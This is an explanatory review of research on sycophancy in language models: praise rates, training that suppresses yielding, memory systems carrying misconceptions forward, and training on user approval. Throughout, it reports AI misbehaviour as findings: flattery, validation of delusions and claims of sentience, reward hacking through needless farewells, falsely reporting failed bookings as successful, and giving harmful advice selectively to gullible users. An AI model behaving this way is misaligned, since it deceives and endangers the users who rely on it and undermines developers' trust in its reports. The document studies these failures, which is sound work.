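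Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 12.0% of replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate again varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 41.9% in replies about moral reasoning, 1.3% in those about economics and 0.3% in those about chemistry. Models may flatter users more readily when there is no clear right answer, as with much business advice.

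If praise from the user also makes the model praise the user more, the two could encourage each other over several turns. There is some evidence that the model's praise could influence the user. *Sycophantic Praise* cites research in which praise from computers affected people's mood and trust even when they recognised it as insincere. Neither *Sycophantic Praise* nor FIGS tests whether the user's praise makes the model praise them more. The users in *Sycophantic Praise* offer answers and opinions for the model to evaluate, and the experiment does not vary whether they praise the model. FIGS records praise that follows many kinds of user message, so its 16% figure cannot show what caused the praise.

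Testing the other half would take only a small change to the method. Researchers could give the same contribution after either "Great answer" or "OK, I have read that" and compare the excess praise in the next few replies. The model's earlier replies would have to be identical in both versions, since a model that has flattered the user once may keep doing so even if the user never compliments it. Researchers should also count corrections separately, because a model could call the owner perceptive and still point out that the dates count against X.

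### Could training against yielding make over-commitment worse?

Developers can reduce yielding by teaching a model to keep its answer when a user objects. If the model learns to keep its answers in general, it may also ignore good evidence that they are wrong.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer after an unsupported objection, and how often it corrected a wrong one after reading relevant evidence. They then trained the models on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure.

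The results varied greatly by model and dataset. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected wrong ones 54 points less often when it saw the evidence. On questions about little-known people and things, it abandoned right answers 42 points less often and corrected wrong ones 10 points more often. Three of the four models yielded less often on all four datasets, but each also became worse at using evidence on three of the datasets, although some of these losses were only a few points. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, had rarely yielded before, and the training made it yield more.

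A likely reason for the losses is that the model's original answer was right in every training example, so the model could succeed by always keeping its answer, without learning to judge evidence. Ma and colleagues also trained models on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. On the fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B then abandoned right answers 26 points less often and became slightly better at using evidence. The combined training failed to improve both behaviours in some cases, including Llama's answers to mathematics problems.

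The lost corrections are a form of over-commitment, but nobody had praised the answers, so the experiment does not show whether the training would make praise more harmful. The training might make a model harder to correct after praise by teaching it to keep its answers, or it might weaken the effect of praise by teaching the model to give little weight to users' opinions, including their approval. The training described in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) aimed to reduce the weight models give to users' opinions, and it made them less likely to repeat a user's answer to questions with no correct answer. To teach a model to handle praise, developers could add examples in which the user endorses a wrong answer and the model corrects it.

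In some recent commercial models, too, resistance to users goes with resistance to evidence. Shapira and colleagues suggested answers that differed from the model's own, half of them right and half wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a more reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would do better on a sycophancy test, but partly because it is less likely to change its answer whatever the source. Instructing a model to resist the user's opinion lowered both of its rates, even though the instructions did not mention other sources.

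Other results suggest that a model can resist pressure without becoming stubborn. *Room to Reconsider* found that reducing yielding also reduced self-correction when the model had to keep its replies short, but not when it had room to reason. In FIGS, an instruction to prioritise accuracy cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27% to 3% without making it reject good evidence. With the same instruction, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to users' feelings and circumstances in 42% of the scenarios that tested this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that also asked for warmth prevented most of these added failures in the four models Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on.

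In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested an instruction that may suit cases of praise better than a general warning. They asked models to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy almost to zero in the six models, which still responded to real evidence. A direct instruction not to be sycophantic had a moderate effect and sometimes backfired. The café chatbot could similarly consider what it would advise if the owner had doubted X. The date when sales began to fall and the report about the two regulars would count equally in both cases, so any large difference in its advice would have to come from the owner's opinion.

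## Real conversations, memory and training on user reactions

Real conversations show praise as it occurs in normal use, but its effect is much harder to separate from other influences than when a conversation is replayed with one line changed. Praise can also affect later conversations through memory or further training.

### How often users approve

Written praise was rare in early chatbot logs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched a public collection of a million chats with 25 models for messages that reacted to the model's last reply. They read 223 conversations by hand and found 101 reactions. Only 9 were positive, such as "thank you" or "that's correct". In the others, users rephrased their request, corrected the model or asked for clarification.

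They then had a language model search the 334,319 conversations that went beyond a single exchange. It found about 10,600 positive reactions, or about three per hundred conversations, and about 15 times as many negative ones. Only 43% of the reactions it picked out in the hand-read sample matched those the researchers had identified. But it did not confuse positive reactions with negative ones, so the imbalance is probably real. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the likely reason is that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it is less useful.

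A newer paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message. This rate isn't comparable to the earlier one for praise in words, because adding a heart takes a separate gesture and this count is per message. Users often gave hearts to close a conversation warmly. Approval that ends a conversation can't change a later answer in it, but it can still affect other conversations.

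### Two weeks of ordinary use

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at American colleges to send their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's exchanges in one conversation, which grew to an average of 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens. They then gave these conversations to five models and added new requests for personal advice.

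The ten requests came from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so an answer that found no fault with the writer counted as sycophantic. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters in 81.5% of a test sample. Jain and colleagues also condensed each conversation into a short profile of the user, as a chatbot's memory feature might. The table shows each model's rate of sycophantic answers without any context, and how many percentage points the two kinds of context added.

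| Model | No context | User's conversation | User's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

These estimates are less precise than they look. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so each estimate strictly describes only the eight of the 38 participants who were neither. The separate terms were not significant, so the effect may be similar for everyone, but the sample is too small to be sure.

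The results also don't show what in the conversations made the models more agreeable. A two-week conversation is long, reveals what the user believes, contains many earlier replies by the chatbot and may include some praise. To measure the effect of length alone, Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length. Those added 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The students' own conversations added 4, 12 and 25 points respectively, leaving −1, 3 and 10 points for everything specific to the users.

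Praise could account for only part of those differences. The students' conversations also differed from the computer-generated ones in the beliefs and habits the students brought to them and in the replies from GPT-4.1 Mini, an agreeable model. The 10-point difference for Llama is also doubtful, because the researchers had to discard the conversations that made the model write gibberish, which were 38% of the students' and 55% of the computer-generated ones.

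Beliefs did matter in a second task, in which two models explained political policies and the students rated how well each explanation matched their views. The match improved only when a model could infer those views from the conversation. To isolate the effect of praise, researchers could replay the same 38 conversations with the approving messages made neutral.

### Conversations that fed false beliefs

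Approval may matter more in very long and emotional conversations. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who, over 300 hours, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. This case illustrates how a user and a chatbot might strengthen each other's confidence in an idea, but a single case can't show what effect each side's approval had.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot, in most cases GPT-4o. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as belief in a homemade theory of physics or in a conscious chatbot. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and its labels matched those of human raters 78% of the time in a test sample.

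More than 70% of the chatbots' messages to these users contained some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% ascribed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. The users showed affection in return. One thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for", and it replied that it was proud to have walked this path with the user. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long.

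These are correlations, and the topic of a conversation could explain them. A romantic role-play contains affectionate messages from both sides, regardless of which side influences the other. The sample also includes only people whose conversations had gone wrong, many of them from a support group, so it can't show whether mutual approval is any rarer in harmless chats. Most importantly, the logs show mutual affection, which is related to praise but different from it. None of the 28 categories records a user agreeing with a chatbot's claim or complimenting its answer.

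Replays of these conversations give better evidence about the effect of conversation length. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs and had each model write the next reply. Delusional content, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious, appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and about 50% of GPT-4o's. But adding earlier messages from the same conversation made several kinds of harmful reply more common. For example, when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

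A model might copy bad behaviour from earlier replies, as it copies other habits, so Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often those replies had already shown the behaviour. A hundred extra messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment to the user by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. Something besides the chatbot's earlier behaviour therefore seems to matter. It could be the user's beliefs, the user's affection or the length of the conversation. No version of the test removed the user's approval and kept the rest, so the effect of approval can't be separated from these other factors.

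### What memory keeps

A memory feature condenses a conversation into short notes and adds some of them to the prompt of a later chat. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, these notes had a larger effect than the conversations themselves on three of the five models.

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, but the full conversation did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information about the user, though a profile may also make it easier for a model to guess what the user would like to hear.

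In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences. They generated short conversations in which a user holds a misconception, then asked a model a question it would get wrong if it adopted that misconception. The model read either the whole conversation or notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep). The researchers measured how often an answer that was right without any context changed to the one the misconception favoured.

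With the whole conversation in view, GPT-5.2 changed 5.7% of its right answers to moral questions. With notes from a memory system instead, it changed 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) or 41.2% (Mem0). The people who originally rated the moral questions strongly agreed with each other, so most of these changes were probably mistakes. On questions about science and medicine, the rates were only 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6–3.7% with notes.

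The notes and the surrounding prompt both contributed. On the moral questions, the rate was 12.6% when a plain prompt contained the whole conversation and 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as memories. When notes replaced the conversation, the rate was 27.7% with the plain prompt and 31.2% when the prompt presented the notes as memories. A developer could therefore reduce the problem somewhat just by rewording the prompt.

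Bensal and colleagues also varied how the assistant and the user reacted to each other in the original conversation. The table shows how often the model switched from a right answer to a moral question to the user's mistaken one.

| Original conversation | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supports the misconception | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant criticises it, user keeps it | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
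| Assistant criticises it, user accepts the correction | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Mem0's notes carried the misconception forward about as strongly whether the assistant had supported or criticised it. Mem0 mostly records what the user says, so it tends to leave out the assistant's objections. The user's acceptance of a correction had a large effect in all three systems. This acceptance is the closest the experiment comes to a user endorsing a model's answer, and it helped because the answer was right. When the user's belief was right from the start, stored notes also led models to correct many of their own mistakes.

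Memory could make things worse when a user endorses a wrong answer that the model proposed, although nobody in this experiment did so. Suppose the café owner writes "I agree, it is the new café", and the memory system saves "The user thinks a new café caused the fall in sales". The note leaves out that the chatbot suggested this explanation and that it was a guess. A month later, the chatbot would read its own explanation as the view of someone who knows the business, and might treat it as independent evidence.

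A better note would record who proposed the explanation and how certain it was. Bensal and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both speakers. The rate of mistaken changes on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model's recall of facts from long conversations did not get worse. Warning the model that its notes might contain misconceptions reduced the rate only to 26.5%.

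It is uncertain how often any of this happens in commercial chatbots, which may build and use memories differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy in ChatGPT, but that the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

### From a heart to changed weights

In training, approval can become a reward in the literal sense. Ordinary preference training usually relies on paid raters, but a developer can also use the reactions of the people who use the product. Han and colleagues at Meta did this with hearts:

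1. A user adds a heart to one of the chatbot's replies.
2. The developer collects replies with and without hearts and trains a reward model to predict which replies will get one.
3. The chatbot writes four replies to a new prompt, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the best-scoring reply more likely.

The reward model learns by minimising a standard measure of prediction error:

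$$L = -\bigl[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the reply received a heart and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a heart. For a reply that received a heart, predicting 90% gives an error of about 0.1, while predicting 10% gives 2.3. The training set had a million examples, and the researchers raised the share with hearts to 10% so the model had enough of them to learn from.

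Neither the formula nor the data includes whether a reply was true. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also tended to score justified refusals low, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. They therefore combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

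| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbot therefore learned to end conversations. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply while the user was still writing. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

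The gain in approval was small in absolute terms. A 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% is about 3 more hearts per 10,000 replies, while replies containing "bye" rose by about 200 per 10,000. The more cheerful tone also affected users who had never given a heart, because the same model weights produce every user's replies.

Developers can use written praise, such as a user's "thank you", in the same way, and training on the praised replies changes the model's weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on about 8,400 replies that users had approved of in words. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69–81.5% of comparisons. The original models had only learned to predict text, so training on almost any reasonable chat replies might have helped.

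### Learning which users to mislead

A model trained on reactions may also learn that different users reward different things. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users, who asked for emotional support, bookings, political opinions or advice on risky decisions. After each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate its best-rated conversations and avoid its worst-rated ones.

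The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. Users couldn't see the error, so they approved of the false report and disapproved of the true one.

In the support conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from a description in its memory and behaved well with everyone else. In one pair of examples, a restaurant owner described losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to help him understand his anger. When the memory described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

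Standard tests for sycophancy did not detect the change because they contained few of the cues that triggered it. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the booking task, using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

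The simulated users limit what these results show about real products. The researchers designed the tasks so that misleading the user would earn approval, and a note describing a user as gullible makes that user unusually easy to identify. In follow-up tests with subtler cues, the model had somewhat more trouble telling users apart. But the same incentive exists with real users. If a developer rewards approval and some people approve of harmful answers, a model scores highest by giving harmful answers only to those people.

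### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

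OpenAI published a longer account in May. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change looked useful on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought the button feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

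User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the favourable numbers. Counting thumbs-up reactions can't show that a model has learned to seek them too much, because such a model also scores well.

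This account is good evidence that OpenAI trained on users' approval and then released a more sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence that this training was the main cause, because the company changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that removed only the new reward.

### Thanks for a failed task

Users also thank a chatbot out of politeness, or because they don't know that it has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a small model that learned from users' reactions. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users. A second, frozen model judged from the users' reactions which attempts had succeeded, and the first model trained on those attempts that night.

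In the first set of experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store. When it trained on purchases that really were good, its test score rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. When an early version of the frozen model chose the training examples, scores in three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In each of those three runs, the model had trained on one to three failed attempts for which the user had politely thanked it. In one attempt, it bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, but the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me". The frozen model gave that reaction the top rating, so the shopping model learned to imitate the failed attempt.

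Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of five runs scored 53–60, close to the 63 scored by runs with true outcomes. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 in the runs with true outcomes, but it is not clear that this caused the decline.

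Careful reading doesn't help when users can't judge the result. In a second set of experiments, the model worked in customer service, and the outcomes were recorded in a database that customers never saw. About 80% of the examples it trained on were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked it. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. Its score also fell, to 13%, when it trained only on real successes, so the mistaken thanks can explain only part of the decline. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

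Such thanks are a poor guide to success. Before any training, the frozen model read approval in 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of about 8, so approval was good evidence of success. In airline conversations, it read approval in 6% of successes and 30% of failures, a ratio of 0.2, so approval was evidence of failure. Some airline tasks required the model to refuse what the customer wanted, and customers may be less inclined to thank an agent that refuses their request.

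All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But the café owner is in a similar position to the airline customers. The owner might thank the chatbot for its advice on prices weeks before finding out whether it worked, and a system trained on that reaction would learn only that the advice had sounded good.

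### Do users exploit a reward?

A user who writes "Great answer" gives approval and receives nothing, so it reverses the roles to say that users who praise a chatbot inadvertently exploit its reward.

Within a single conversation, a user's reaction is a "reward" at most by analogy, because no training takes place. The user may influence the next answer without meaning to, and is also the person most likely to be misled by it. If the café owner's agreement makes the chatbot more confident in its guess, the owner is somewhat reassured and may cut prices for no good reason.

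The phrase describes memory only slightly better, because a stored note isn't a score and the model doesn't learn to earn more notes. "Inadvertently" is accurate, though, since people rarely think about how a passing remark will affect a chat next month. Again, the user is the one misled, since they may mistake an old guess for fresh advice.

When a model is trained on user reactions, those reactions are a real reward, which users usually supply without meaning to teach the model anything. The trained model exploits that reward by learning to get approval without giving a better answer, for example by adding a needless farewell or falsely reporting a booking. Some users deliberately give dishonest reactions to corrupt a model, and they could also be said to exploit the reward.

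Training on approval gives users friendlier replies, which many of them like, and gives the developer better ratings and perhaps more loyal customers. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 points higher, the user's odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher, though this is only a correlation. Training on approval also harms people who act on agreeable but wrong answers, including people who never rated a reply. Approval can mislead developers as well, as a favourable trial misled OpenAI.

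How much one person's praise matters depends on where the training takes place. In Meta's data, a single heart was one of about 100,000. In Kongsilp's experiments, which imitate a model that learns on its owner's phone or laptop, the frozen model chose at most six lessons on the first night. Seven shopping runs included a failure among those lessons, and six of those runs ended with a score between 0 and 3. A user who thanks such a model just to be polite could make it perform worse by the next morning.
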